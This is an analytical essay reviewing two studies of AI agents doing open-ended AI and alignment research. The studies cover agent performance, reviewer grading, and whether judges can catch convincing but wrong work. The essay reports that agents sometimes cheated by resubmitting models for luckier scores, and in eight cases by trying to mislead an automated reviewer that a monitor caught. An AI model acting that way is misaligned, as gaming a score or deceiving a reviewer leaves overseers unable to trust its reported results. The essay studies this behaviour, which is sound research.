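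This result is encouraging for a plan in which each generation helps align the next, but the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent pace. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve its score on the same kind of audit that the experimenters used to judge the result, and the audit covered only the ten known problems. Nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

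A monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reported. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a harder kind of task. They used the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how people can control them, which has some bearing on safety. The other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI, and computing power for experiments.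 The original authors then graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering and impressed the researchers with their reading of earlier work. But the two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with reasonable ideas, then abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

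Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. However, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways in a further run of one question.

The main agents in both studies ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They did well when they could use a score to see whether they were improving, and badly when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. The studies differed in other ways too, but this pattern fits the fear that AIs will speed up work on capabilities more than the hardest work on alignment. Chen and colleagues raise a similar concern that harder alignment failures may appear only during days of work, which makes each experiment slow.

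The rejected papers only partly support Wentworth, whose story depends on research that is both wrong and convincing. The papers were poor research, but they didn't fool anyone. The agents reported their negative results honestly, and the AI reviewer built into their setup never accepted a draft.

Neither study tested problems whose answers people can't check. Chen and colleagues chose problems with tests that could settle whether a method worked, and Kirgis and colleagues used judges who had spent months on the same questions. Researchers could come closer by giving AIs a problem with a known answer and counting how often judges who don't know the answer accept a wrong one. The researchers would still have to guess how well the judges would do on a problem that nobody has solved.
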